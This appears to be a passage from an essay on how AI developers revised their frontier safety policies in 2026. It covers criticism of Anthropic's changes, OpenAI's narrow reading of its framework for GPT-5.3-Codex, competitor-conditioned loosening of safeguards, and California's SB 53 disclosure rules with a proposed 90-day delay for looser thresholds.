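Public criticism was harsher by November 2026. *Policy can still work on short timelines* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) quotes an open letter accusing Anthropic of having "quietly weakened its safety pledges" while using its reputation for safety to attract investors and staff. Its signatories included the psychologist Steven Pinker and the AI safety researcher Nate Soares. "Quietly" is an unfair description of version 3.0, which Anthropic published with a long explanation, though it better fits the change to the insider rule.

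A company that interprets its own policy can move a line without editing it. OpenAI's most disputed change of 2026, which concerned GPT-5.3-Codex, was of this kind. The company left its thresholds unchanged but read its framework more narrowly than its critics did.

Both companies' policies now depend partly on what competitors do. If each developer may loosen its safeguards once a rival has done so, one careless release can allow all the others to do the same. OpenAI's conditions and Anthropic's minimum protections against biological weapons limit this loosening, but the companies themselves judge whether they have met the conditions.

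SB 53 mildly restrains such revisions. A large developer that materially changes its framework must publish the new version and a justification within 30 days, but no official has to approve the change. The wording apparently allows a company to loosen a threshold, release a model the next day and explain the change four weeks later. A waiting period would prevent this. If stricter thresholds took effect at once and looser ones only after 90 days, a company could still correct a bad threshold, but it could not loosen one in time to release a model that was ready to launch.

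California's November report proposes a bigger change, since the state would set the baseline standards instead of the companies. Governor-elect Xavier Becerra has promised to work with the legislature on the report's recommendations starting in January 2027.
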